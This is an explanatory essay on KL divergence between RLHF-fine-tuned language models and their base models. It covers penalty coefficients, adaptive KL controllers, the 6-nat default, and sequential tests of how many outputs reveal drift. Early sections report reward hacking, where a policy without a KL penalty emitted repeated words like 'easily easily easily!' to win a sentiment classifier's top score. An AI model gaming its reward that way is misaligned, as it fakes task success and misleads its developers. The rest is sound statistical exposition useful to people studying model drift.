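# KL budgets for fine-tuned language models, read as distinguishability from the base model

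## What KL measures between a fine-tuned model and its base

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. When developers fine-tune a large language model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that its outputs earn higher scores, the model drifts from its starting point. Developers often limit or report this drift as a KL in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. In statistics, KL is also the average evidence that one observation contributes to a test between two hypotheses. A KL figure for a fine-tuned model therefore bears on how easily an observer could tell, from outputs alone, that the model has changed.

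### The probability of a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the output is complete. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) writes the probability of the whole sequence as the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it. If a model gives the first token of a reply a probability of 0.5, and the second a probability of 0.2 given the first, the pair has a probability of 0.1. A response of 24 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about one in 17 million. Because these products become so small, software usually stores the logarithms of the probabilities and adds them instead of multiplying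 the probabilities.

A prompt is the text a model receives, and a response is one complete output to that prompt. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so a language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. The base policy, ρ, is the model before reinforcement learning; many papers call it the reference policy. The fine-tuned policy, π, is the model afterwards. The probability that π gives to response y after prompt x is π(y|x), and the probability that ρ gives to it is ρ(y|x).

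The base policy has usually been through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, although developers also use "base" for a model fresh from pretraining on raw text. The base policy also includes the sampling settings. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) sharpened the next-token probabilities of their model, a version of GPT-2, before reinforcement learning began, and then measured drift from the sharpened model.

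### Why training holds a model near its base

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from judgments that people find easier to make than to spell out as a rule. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), labelers read a Reddit post with two summaries and picked the better one. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those picks. They then had the policy write summaries, scored each finished one with the reward model, and used a reinforcement learning algorithm to make high-scoring summaries more probable.

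RLHF and related training can change a model greatly. Lambert gives two models the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. A pretrained Llama model supplies George W. Bush's name, then continues with calendar facts and scraps of web pages. A Tülu model, after RLHF and other training, answers in two sentences and stops.

A reward model is only a proxy for what the labelers want, and it has learned from a limited range of text. In the simplest setup Ziegler and colleagues tried, all of that text came from ρ. If π moves far from ρ, the reward model must score text unlike anything in its training data, and the optimization will tend to find text that the reward model scores too highly. Researchers call this reward hacking.

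Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without a KL penalty to continue passages of fiction, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. For three unrelated passages, it produced the same string of repeated words, ending in "easily easily easily!" The classifier's average score for such output corresponded to a 99.97% probability that the text was positive. Adding a bonus for varied output, still without a KL penalty, also produced gibberish, so the penalty must do more than prevent repetition.

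The usual remedy is to penalize the policy for moving away from ρ. Training subtracts β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) from each response's score, where β is the KL coefficient. A response that is much more likely under π than under ρ therefore needs extra reward to offset the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues needed it for a third reason, to keep continuations coherent and on topic when their labelers judged only style. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) describes the purpose more generally as preserving the reference policy's existing knowledge.

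Later experiments support this. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy optimized against an ordinary proxy reward without the penalty ended with low performance and high KL, while one trained with the penalty did much better. The same work reports that a deliberately cautious reward model made the penalty unnecessary, which suggests that the underlying problem is the reward and that distance from ρ is a stand-in for it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly argues that a KL limit caps the damage a flawed reward can do but does not fix the reward. It also cites large training runs for reasoning, some with rule-based rewards, that drop the penalty. A developer who drops it can still measure the KL at the end. The penalty remains standard elsewhere, and Lambert describes it as the most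 popular way of restraining RLHF as of 2026.

### The log-likelihood ratio, KL and the nat

The quantity inside the penalty is the log-likelihood ratio of a response:

log π(y|x) − log ρ(y|x)

The log probability ratio, log(π/ρ), is positive when the fine-tuned policy π gives the response a higher probability than the base policy ρ does, negative when it gives a lower one, and zero when the two are equal. KL(π‖ρ) is the average of this ratio over responses sampled from π. From here on, "KL" alone means this average, and for a set of prompts it is also averaged over the prompts.

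As a toy example, suppose the vocabulary has three words, *good*, *fine* and *bad*, the prompt is "The film was", and each response is a single word. Reinforcement learning for positive sentiment has moved probability from *bad* to *good*.

| Response | ρ | π | π/ρ | Log-likelihood ratio (nats) | π × log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | +1.099 | +0.659 |
| fine | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
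| bad | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.609 | −0.161 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | | 0.498 |

KL(π‖ρ) is the total in the last column, 0.498 nats. Each nat of evidence multiplies the likelihood ratio by e, about 2.72. The response *good* provides 1.099 nats, the logarithm of 3, so a reader who initially considered the two policies equally likely would now think the fine-tuned one three times as likely as the base. If the response were *bad* instead, the reader would favour the base policy by five to one. π produces *bad* one time in ten, so a single output from π can favour the base policy, but the average evidence over π's outputs cannot, because KL is never negative. It is zero only when the two policies assign the same probability to every response.

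Nobody can fill in the whole table for a real model. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10^113 continuations of 24 tokens, so practitioners estimate KL from samples instead. They draw responses from π, look up the probability each model gave to every token, add up the differences in log-probability along each response, and average the sums. Lambert gives code for the sum, and *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026) applies the same method to a language model and a deployed variant of it. The method requires token probabilities from both models, which a developer has but an outsider who sees only text may not.

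### A test between two models

Ziegler and colleagues encountered the question of detection by accident. To check the quality of the labeling, the company that supplied their labelers mixed fresh items with benchmark items made from samples of the base model ρ. The researchers note that the two kinds were indistinguishable while the fine-tuned model π equalled ρ, but became distinguishable as training went on.

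Distinguishability can be defined exactly by the error rates of a tester who receives a response and must decide whether the base or the fine-tuned policy produced it. The false alarm rate, α, is the chance that the tester declares drift when the response came from the base policy. The miss rate is the chance that the tester declares no drift when it came from the fine-tuned policy. The average error is the mean of these two rates, and guessing gives 50%. Unless otherwise stated, "average error" refers to the best available test.

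The best tests all use the log-likelihood ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (stated in *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations*, 2026), for a fixed false alarm rate, no test has a lower miss rate than one that declares drift whenever the log-likelihood ratio passes a threshold. A tester who cares only about the average of the two error rates sets the threshold at zero and chooses whichever policy gives the response the higher probability.

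In the film example, that means declaring drift on *good* and no drift on *bad*. *Fine* is a tie. If the tester treats *fine* as no drift, the false alarm rate is 20% (the base policy's probability of *good*) and the miss rate is 40% (the fine-tuned policy's probability of *fine* or *bad*). Treating *fine* as drift changes the rates to 50% and 10%. The average error is 30% either way.

That 30% can be calculated more quickly from the total variation distance between the two policies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, here (0.4 + 0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4. The best average error is half of one minus this distance, or (1 − 0.4)/2 = 30%. *Machine learning phase transitions* (2023) derives this relation for a single observation. KL does not appear in the formula. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) notes that KL is easier to manipulate than total variation,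 but that only total variation is tied directly to the probability of error.

In the test, KL(π‖ρ) is the average log-likelihood ratio when the fine-tuned policy π produces the output. In the film example, a tester who reads outputs of π sees *good* 60% of the time and gains 1.099 nats towards the right answer, sees *fine* 30% of the time and gains nothing, and sees *bad* 10% of the time and loses 1.609 nats. The average gain is 0.498 nats, the same sum as in the table.

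Swapping the policies gives a different value, KL(ρ‖π) = 0.585 nats in this example. It measures how strongly, on average, the evidence from a base-policy response favors the base policy over the fine-tuned policy.

### What the average leaves out

Two changes to a model can have the same KL but differ a lot in how easy they are to detect. Suppose a base policy gives one stock reply in 1 response out of 3,750, and fine-tuning raises this to 1 in 10 while making every other response slightly rarer in proportion. KL(π‖ρ) is again 0.498 nats. The stock reply is 375 times as likely under the fine-tuned policy, but even that policy gives a different reply nine times out of ten, which leaves the tester with almost no evidence. The lowest average error a tester can achieve on a single response is 45%, against 30% in the film example.

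Cosmologists have had the same difficulty. In *Beyond the Kullback–Leibler divergence*, Samandar, Martin Barandiaran and colleagues (2026) describe forecasts about the shape of the universe that set the threshold of detectability at a KL of 1 nat, and another analysis that treats anything below about 4.6 nats as very hard to distinguish. They find nothing in the definition of KL that favours a boundary at 1. How often a test succeeds depends on the whole distribution of the log-likelihood ratio under both hypotheses, and KL is only its mean under one of them.

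Published KL targets for language models are often larger than the half nat of these examples. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the penalty during training to reach 6 nats for vividly descriptive continuations and 10 nats for cheerful ones. A response that carried exactly 6 nats would favour the fine-tuned policy by about 400 to 1, but 6 is an average, so one output may not be enough. As the stock reply shows, a few responses can carry most of the evidence while many others carry almost none. The word *samples* is also ambiguous. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), for instance, counts the tokens, rather than the responses, that a likelihood-ratio test needs to show that one model predicts text better than another. If a developer says "we allowed 6 nats", can we tell how many outputs would reveal the change?

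## How KL targets are set and held during training

Developers control a model's final KL from its base indirectly, through the KL coefficient β, which sets how strongly training penalizes drift. The final KL also depends on the reward and on how long training lasts. A developer can fix β and accept the resulting KL, or choose a target KL and let the software adjust β until the policy reaches it. The familiar target of 6 nats comes from the second approach.

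### The policy that the penalty favors

The penalty turns the reward for response y to prompt x into

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x))

where r is the reward model's score. On average over responses from π, this is the expected score minus β KL(π‖ρ). The policy that maximizes the average is a reweighted copy of the base policy:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that depends on its score, then divides by Z(x) so that the results sum to one. The smaller β is, the more a difference in score changes the probabilities.

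Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a 2026 course on post-training, derives the connection by asking how far any policy π lies from π*. Substituting the formula for π* into the definition of KL gives, for a single prompt,

KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖ρ) − (average r under π)/β + log Z(x)

Multiplying by −β and rearranging gives

(average r under π) − β KL(π‖ρ) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

Training maximizes the left side. On the right, only the last term depends on π, so the right side is largest when KL(π‖π*) is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

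The film example fits this form. Suppose the reward model scores *good* at 1.099, *fine* at 0 and *bad* at −1.609, and β is 1. The three factors are then 3, 1 and 0.2. Multiplying the base probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 by these factors gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which is the example's fine-tuned policy, 0.498 nats from its base. If the developer halves β, the factors become 9, 1 and 0.04. After division by Z, the optimal policy answers *good* 85% of the time, *fine* 14% and *bad* 1%, and the KL is 1.08 nats.

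Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as a Bayesian update. The base policy is the prior, the factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. On this reading, the penalty defines the developer's goal as a full range of responses shifted towards the better ones. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The Bayesian view does not determine how strong the evidence should be. Korbak and colleagues concede that it offers limited guidance on choosing settings for RLHF experiments, which include β.

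### Why β alone does not determine the KL

The reward r and the coefficient β appear in the formula for π* only as the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A coefficient of 0.1 is therefore a poor guide to drift unless the scale of the reward is known.

The dependence is easiest to see when rewards follow a bell curve. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the scores of the base policy's responses are Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Multiplying this curve by exp(r/β) moves its center up by σ²/β and leaves its width unchanged. The constant Z works out so that a response with score r has the log-likelihood ratio

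(r − μ)/β − σ²/(2β²)

Under the optimal policy, r − μ averages σ²/β. The average log-likelihood ratio is then σ²/β² − σ²/(2β²), so

KL(π*‖ρ) = σ²/(2β²)

When the reward scores have a standard deviation σ of 1, a KL coefficient β of about 0.29 gives a KL of 6 nats, and a β of about 0.22 gives 10 nats. If another reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 2, the same β of about 0.29 gives 24 nats.

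Ziegler and colleagues removed much of this ambiguity by rescaling their reward model so that its scores had mean 0 and variance 1 on the base policy's outputs. Some ambiguity remains because they computed the variance over prompts and responses together. Part of that variance comes from differences in average score between prompts, which cannot affect the policy because Z(x) cancels any reward shared by all responses to a prompt. If half the variance lay between prompts, a β of 0.29 would lead to about 3 nats of KL instead of 6.

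The Gaussian formula also breaks down when β is small. For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, with summaries of up to 75 tokens. With σ = 1, the formula gives 50 nats for the news articles and about 556 for the Reddit posts. For the Reddit posts, the average reward would have to be 33 standard deviations above the base policy's average, and no reward model's scores will stay Gaussian that far out.

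Training may also stop well short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues checked this on a mock task where the reward was their sentiment classifier, so they knew it exactly. They estimated the best achievable reward by drawing many continuations from ρ and weighting each by exp(r/β). After training on 2 million continuations, as in their main runs, their policies earned clearly less than the optimal policy at the same KL. Longer training closed most of the gap. They could not make the comparison at larger KLs because it would have required too many samples from ρ to find the high-reward continuations that dominate the estimate.

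### The adaptive controller

The KL a training run reaches also depends on its random seed, the number that initializes a program's random choices. Two runs that differ only in their seeds draw different samples, so their training diverges. Ziegler and colleagues found that models with the same β but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. A policy that has drifted further has usually gained more reward by doing so, so a higher score might mean only that one run drifted further than another.

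For some experiments, they therefore fixed the KL and let β vary. After each measurement, their controller computes the relative error, which is the current KL minus the target, divided by the target. It clips this error to between −0.2 and 0.2, then updates the coefficient:

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × clipped error)

β rises when the KL is too high, so the penalty pulls the policy back, and falls when the KL is too low, so the policy can move more freely. The next table shows five updates with a target of 6 nats and a starting β of 0.2, using invented KL readings to illustrate each case.

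| Update | Measured KL (nats) | Relative error | Clipped error | New β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | −0.50 | −0.20 | 0.1960 |
| 2 | 5.4 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.1940 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1940 |
| 4 | 6.6 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.1960 |
| 5 | 9.0 | +0.50 | +0.20 | 0.1999 |

The clipping limits each change in β to 2%, however large the error, so the controller needs about 35 updates to double or halve β. The main runs of Ziegler and colleagues were long enough for this, since two million continuations in batches of 1,024 make about 1,950 batches.

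Besides the targets of 6 and 10 nats for descriptive and cheerful continuations, the paper used a target of 8 nats for the mock task, where it plotted the average and range of five seeds. All three applied to 24-token continuations. The paper does not derive these numbers, but it shows the trade-off behind them: a policy allowed to move further from ρ earns more reward but writes less natural text. The stated reason for holding KL at a target was to make runs comparable, not to keep an observer from detecting the drift.

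Lambert notes that the 2017 paper that introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used, already included a variant that doubled or halved a penalty to keep KL near a target. However, that KL compared the policy before and after an update, so it limited the size of each step but not the total distance from the starting model.

### How 6 nats became a default

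The number then spread through software. TRL, a widely used training library from Hugging Face, began with a worked example, *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews*, in which GPT-2 learns to continue film reviews cheerfully. The target is 6, the starting β is 0.2, and most of the settings come from the paper by Ziegler and colleagues, according to a comment. The responses are only 4 to 15 tokens long. The task is also closer to the paper's cheerful continuations, for which the target was 10.

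The example did not rescale the reward as the paper did. It used the classifier's raw output, which is about 2.6 for "this movie was really good!!" and −2.7 for the same sentence with "bad". A starting β of 0.2 therefore permits a different amount of drift than it would with a reward of variance 1. A KL target of 6 nats means the same thing whatever the units of the reward, but the controller has to reach it. The documentation says the KL had probably not converged to its target by the end of training, and suggests training longer or starting with a higher coefficient. A higher coefficient would help only if the KL was above 6, because it pulls the policy back toward the base model.

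The controller could do little to correct this. TRL's code replaced the gain of 0.1 with the batch size divided by a setting called the horizon, here 256 divided by 10,000. Each batch could then change β by at most about 0.5%, so the example's 79 batches could raise it from 0.2 to 0.3 at most. A target of 6 in a configuration file therefore doesn't show that the model ended near 6 nats. The average reward on 16 test prompts still rose from 0.16 to 1.69, so a user who looked only at the reward would have seen a successful run.

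In a later version of the library, a target of 6.0 had become the general default. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation for version 0.11.4 lists adaptive control as switched on, with that target, a starting coefficient of 0.2 and a horizon of 10,000, for any task and response length. The same list includes `target_kl`, which defaults to 1.0 and is easy to confuse with the 6.0 target. It belongs to an optional rule for stopping an optimization step early and does not set the distance from the base model.

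Other libraries left the choice to the user. The documentation for CarperAI's trlX library lists a target among its PPO settings but gives no default value. The same is true of PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController*, which implements the same method. Users often chose 6. A run described in Weights & Biases' *trlx LORA support* used this target to train the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J with sequences of up to 48 tokens. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used it with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that answered StackExchange questions in up to 128 tokens.

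The KL target of 6 was first used on 24-token passages of fiction and later applied to outputs of 4 to 128 tokens, so the permitted drift per token varies widely between runs. None of these configurations or documents contains a reason for choosing 6 other than precedent.

### When the controller fails

Zhu and colleagues compared PPO with their own method, advantage-induced policy alignment (APA), which keeps its coefficient fixed and trains the policy directly to match a tilted version of the initial model. In their experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, PPO with the adaptive controller sometimes improved and then deteriorated, most visibly with smaller models. They attributed the deterioration to the controller.

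Researchers trained a 125-million-parameter model with PPO twice, once with adaptive KL control starting from a β of 0.05 and once with no KL control. Without control, the reward rose higher than APA's, and the KL became much larger. With adaptive control, the reward began to fall midway through training. They attribute this to the policy moving so far from the initial model that the penalty dominated the reward, after which training mostly reduced the penalty.

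The controller can overshoot because every update multiplies the previous KL coefficient, β, so β reflects the accumulated errors of the whole run. If the policy stays above its target for a long time, β keeps climbing, and when the KL finally comes down, β is still high and falls by at most 2% per update. Engineers know this kind of overshoot from other control systems. Lambert points to 2020 work by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel that adjusted penalties in reinforcement learning with a controller that also responds to the current error and to how fast it is changing.

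The ablation is weak evidence against adaptive control in general, however. It used one seed and the smallest model, and it compared an adaptive penalty with no penalty, so it does not show whether PPO with a fixed β would have done better. Zhu and colleagues also saw instability in PPO without the controller, and with their 6-billion-parameter model PPO held its KL slightly better than APA did. For a developer, the more useful finding may be that changing APA's fixed coefficient from 0.1 to 1 with the 125-million-parameter model directly changed how far the policy drifted and how much reward it reached. A fixed coefficient can give steady control if the developer finds the right value by trial.

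### Small coefficients and moving references

Developers have since largely abandoned the controller. According to Lambert, they returned to a small fixed β or, in many recipes for reasoning models, dropped the KL term entirely. Hugging Face deleted the adaptive controller when it rewrote TRL. Open-instruct, the training code behind the OLMo models, uses a fixed β of 0.05 and applies the penalty directly in the training loss. The library verl leaves its KL loss off by default and lists a coefficient of 0.001 for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. These coefficients are hard to compare with each other or with those from 2019, because recipes scale their rewards differently and may either sum or average the penalty over tokens.

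Many current recipes use verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is right. The Gaussian formula would permit very large drift at a coefficient of β = 0.001, but it does not apply to a reward that is either 0 or 1. With so small a β, the optimal policy discards the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their original proportions. Its KL is log(1/p), where p is the base policy's chance of answering correctly. This is 0.69 nats for a problem that the base model solves half the time and 4.6 nats for one that it solves 1% of the time. Making β smaller would hardly change either figure.

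Without a KL penalty, every policy that always answers correctly earns the same reward, whether it keeps the base model's variety or repeats one correct answer word for word. When answers are long, a policy that repeats one answer can be hundreds of nats from the base model. However, Lambert cites *RL's Razor*, a 2026 paper by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, which found that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends towards solutions that stay close to the original policy in KL. This tendency is helpful, but developers can't rely on it to keep the KL below a specific value.

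Some developers keep a KL penalty but update the reference model from which it measures drift. DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1-Zero (2025) describes a KL coefficient of 0.001 and a reference model that the developers replaced with the current policy every 400 training steps. Each replacement resets the penalty to zero, so the policy can keep learning without being penalized for its earlier drift.

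Resets make a logged KL easy to misread, because the KLs from successive rounds do not add up to the KL from the original model. In the Gaussian case, say the first round reaches the optimum 6 nats from ρ. The developer makes this policy the new reference and trains to the optimum again, with the same reward and the same β. The logged KL is again 6 nats. But the two rounds of reweighting multiply to give a factor of exp(2r/β), the same as one round with β half as large, so the policy is now 24 nats from the original model. After a third round it would be 54. To measure the total drift, the developer has to keep the original model and compute the KL against it.

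### Why recent recipes drop the penalty

Several large projects of 2026 have no KL penalty term to log. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert's collaborators tested a small KL penalty in TMax, a recipe for command-line agents. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to 0 in the final recipe.

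One reason for the change is that a program that checks answers is much harder to fool than a reward model trained on human preferences, so there is less need to keep the policy near text that the reward model has seen. Lambert shows a run of this type, in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on about a million episodes with β set to 0. The reward climbed, while the KL from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. Lambert considers this a healthy curve. Practitioners still watch the KL in such runs because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

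Tool use can widen the gap between the model being trained and the copy that generated its data. An agent may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, and the model may have been updated since the earlier turns were generated. The software that generates text can also compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains on it. In the TMax experiments, instability was absent below 5 turns and increased beyond 10. According to Lambert, this gap is the drift that now breaks training, and distance from the starting model matters much less.

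Recent methods limit the gap between the policy being trained and the version that generated its training data. Divergence proximal policy optimization, a 2026 method, estimates how far the two versions disagree at each token and ignores the training signal from tokens where they disagree too much. GLM-5 and Kimi use their own rules for the same purpose. These rules keep each update close to the data it learns from, but they don't limit the total divergence from the base model, which can reach any number of nats over thousands of updates.

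## How many outputs reveal a given KL

Suppose a tester reads responses one at a time, all from the same model, to find out whether it is the base policy ρ or the fine-tuned policy π. The tester, like a developer, has both policies' probabilities for every response. Even then, any reliable test needs a minimum number of responses on average, and that minimum depends on the KL. At small KLs, the minimum is close to the number actually needed. At 6 nats, it is less than one response, and the number actually needed can be far higher.

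### Multiplying the likelihood ratios

The tester starts with a running product of 1 and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio π(y|x)/ρ(y|x) after each response. The tester declares drift as soon as the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. For an α of 1%, the threshold is 100. On a logarithmic scale, the tester adds the log ratios, and the threshold is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

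In the film example, the ratio is 3 for *good*, 1 for *fine* and 0.2 for *bad*. If the model answers *good, good, fine, good, bad, good, good, good*, the running product is 3, 9, 9, 27, 5.4, 16.2, 48.6 and 145.8. The tester declares drift after the eighth response.

This is the one-sided version of a test that Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s. It has no rule for declaring that the model is unchanged. If the responses come from ρ, the product usually falls towards zero, and the tester can keep reading or give up.

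### Why false alarms stay rare

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain the running product as the wealth of a gambler who bets against ρ. The gambler starts with one dollar and stakes everything on each response. The bet multiplies the stake by π(y|x)/ρ(y|x). If ρ is producing the responses, the average multiplier is

Σ ρ(y|x) × π(y|x)/ρ(y|x) = Σ π(y|x) = 1

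For the film example, the sum is 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1. The game is fair, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at one dollar however long the game lasts.

If the gambler stops on reaching 100 dollars, the expected wealth after any number of rounds is still one dollar, because stopping doesn't change expected wealth in a fair game. Wealth can't be negative, so if the probability of having reached 100 dollars were above 1%, the expected wealth would be more than one dollar. That probability is therefore at most 1%. This holds for any number of rounds, so the chance that the product *ever* reaches 100 is also at most 1%.

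This result is Ville's inequality, from 1939. Markov's inequality gives the same limit for a single round chosen in advance. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) presents Ville's inequality as extending that limit to all rounds at once. The tester can therefore check the product after every response and stop at any time. Most conventional tests lose their guarantee under such peeking, which is common. Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

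The true false alarm rate is often lower than α. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) attributes this to the generality of the guarantee. In the film example, the product grows by at most a factor of 3 at each step, so it is between 100 and 300 when it crosses the threshold, and the true rate is between 0.33% and 1%. A tester who will read only a fixed number of responses can use a threshold below 1/α and still keep the false alarm rate at α.

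*Type-II Error Bounds for Test Supermartingales from Lower-Tail Hypotheses* (2026) emphasizes that misses have no such automatic limit. A tester who can keep sampling indefinitely will eventually detect any π with a KL above zero, but the number of outputs needed depends on the KL.

### The expected number of responses

When π produces the responses, each one adds KL(π‖ρ) nats to the log of the product on average. By a result of Wald's, the average total when the test stops is the average number of responses multiplied by the KL. The total must be at least log(1/α) for the test to stop, so

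expected number of responses ≥ log(1/α) / KL(π‖ρ)

Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that this limit applies to every test that keeps the false-alarm probability at or below α and is certain to detect π eventually. The product test approaches the limit as α shrinks.

| KL (nats) | Minimum average responses, α = 1% | Minimum average responses, α = one in a million |
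|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 461 | 1,382 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 138 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 1.4 |

Lowering α from 1% to 0.0001% makes false alarms 10,000 times rarer but only triples the number of responses needed, because that number is proportional to log(1/α).

The actual average is higher than this minimum because the last response usually pushes the total past the threshold. In the film example, the minimum is 9.2 responses, and the last response can overshoot by at most 1.1 nats, so the actual average is at most 11.5. The minimum is close to the actual average when every response adds a little evidence, but well below it when a few responses add a lot.

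Individual tests can also take much longer than the average. Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026), in *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, note that log(1/α)/KL gives only the rough scale of the wait as α shrinks, and that an eventual detection may come too late to be useful. If the log-likelihood ratios are normally distributed and the KL is 0.1 nats, the test takes a little under 50 responses on average, but roughly one run in eight takes more than 80. Clerico and colleagues also show that with a hard deadline, the best procedure reduces to a Neyman–Pearson test on the responses available by then.

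Tolerating some misses lowers the minimum only slightly. Jacobsen, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, derive a bound for tests that must protect the privacy of their data. Without the privacy requirement, it says that a test with miss rate m needs at least this many responses on average:

[(1 − m) log((1 − m)/α) + m log(m/(1 − α))] / KL(π‖ρ)

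With an α of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, the numerator is 3.8 nats instead of 4.6, so at a KL of 0.1 the minimum falls from 46 responses to 38.

If a tester has a batch of fixed size n instead of a stream, then by Stein's lemma the lowest possible miss rate at a fixed false alarm rate shrinks roughly as exp(−n KL(ρ‖π)). This KL runs in the opposite direction from the one developers report. If a tester is monitoring a service that may switch from ρ to π at an unknown moment, then by Lorden's theorem the worst-case average delay in detecting the switch is about log(γ)/KL(π‖ρ), where γ is the average number of responses between false alarms. With a γ of 10,000 and a KL of 0.1 nats, the delay is about 92 responses.

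A model that keeps changing its behavior is harder to test. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sequential test to catch players who depart from an agreed random strategy in a repeated game. The test limits false accusations over an unlimited number of rounds, but it covers only players who depart in the same way every time. To cover arbitrary departures, the paper tests separate batches of rounds and gives up the overall limit on false accusations.

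### Three policies near 6 nats

A tester has to read at least one response anyway, so a minimum of 0.77 responses adds no information. Three policies with KLs near 6 nats show how much the number actually needed can vary.

**A Gaussian shift in reward.** In the Gaussian case from the previous section, the KL penalty favors a policy whose bell curve of reward scores sits σ²/β above the base policy's, at a KL of σ²/(2β²). Measured in standard deviations, the separation between the two centers is

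σ/β = √(2·KL)

At 6 nats, the centers are √12, or about 3.46, standard deviations apart. The likelihood ratio rises with the score and equals 1 halfway between the centers, so the best test is to declare drift for any score above the midpoint. The midpoint is 1.73 standard deviations from each center, and a bell curve has 4.2% of its area beyond that distance on one side. The false alarm rate, the miss rate and their average are therefore all 4.2%.

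**Best-of-1,000.** Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from ρ and keeps the one with the highest reward score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used it alongside reinforcement learning to study how reward changes with KL. The paper put best-of-1,000 at about 6 nats and best-of-60,000 at about 10, which happen to match the two targets that Ziegler and colleagues used.

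Let u be a response's reward rank, meaning the fraction of base responses that score below it. For a response from ρ, every rank between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the density is 1. The best of n responses has a rank below u only if all n of them do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The density of the winner's rank is the derivative, n·u^(n−1). Since the base density is 1, this is also the likelihood ratio. Its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u. For a winning response, log u averages −1/n, so

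KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000, that is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats.

The likelihood ratio equals 1 at the rank u* = n^(−1/(n−1)), which is 0.9931 for n = 1,000. The best test therefore flags drift when a response outscores more than 99.31% of base responses. A base response does so 0.69% of the time, which is the false alarm rate. The test misses a best-of-1,000 response only if all 1,000 draws fall short of that threshold, which happens with probability 0.9931^1000, or about 0.10%. The two error rates average 0.4%.

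The total variation distance follows from the same two probabilities. It is one minus both error rates, or u* − (u*)ⁿ, which simplifies to

n^(−1/(n−1)) × (1 − 1/n)

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) lists this expression among the divergences for best-of-n. The next table compares the exact error with the error for a Gaussian shift at the same KL.

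| n | KL (nats) | Total variation | Average error, best-of-n | Average error, Gaussian shift with the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 37.5% | 37.8% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.78 | 11.0% | 16.9% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.92 | 3.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.992 | 0.4% | 4.3% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.9998 | 0.01% | 1.3% |

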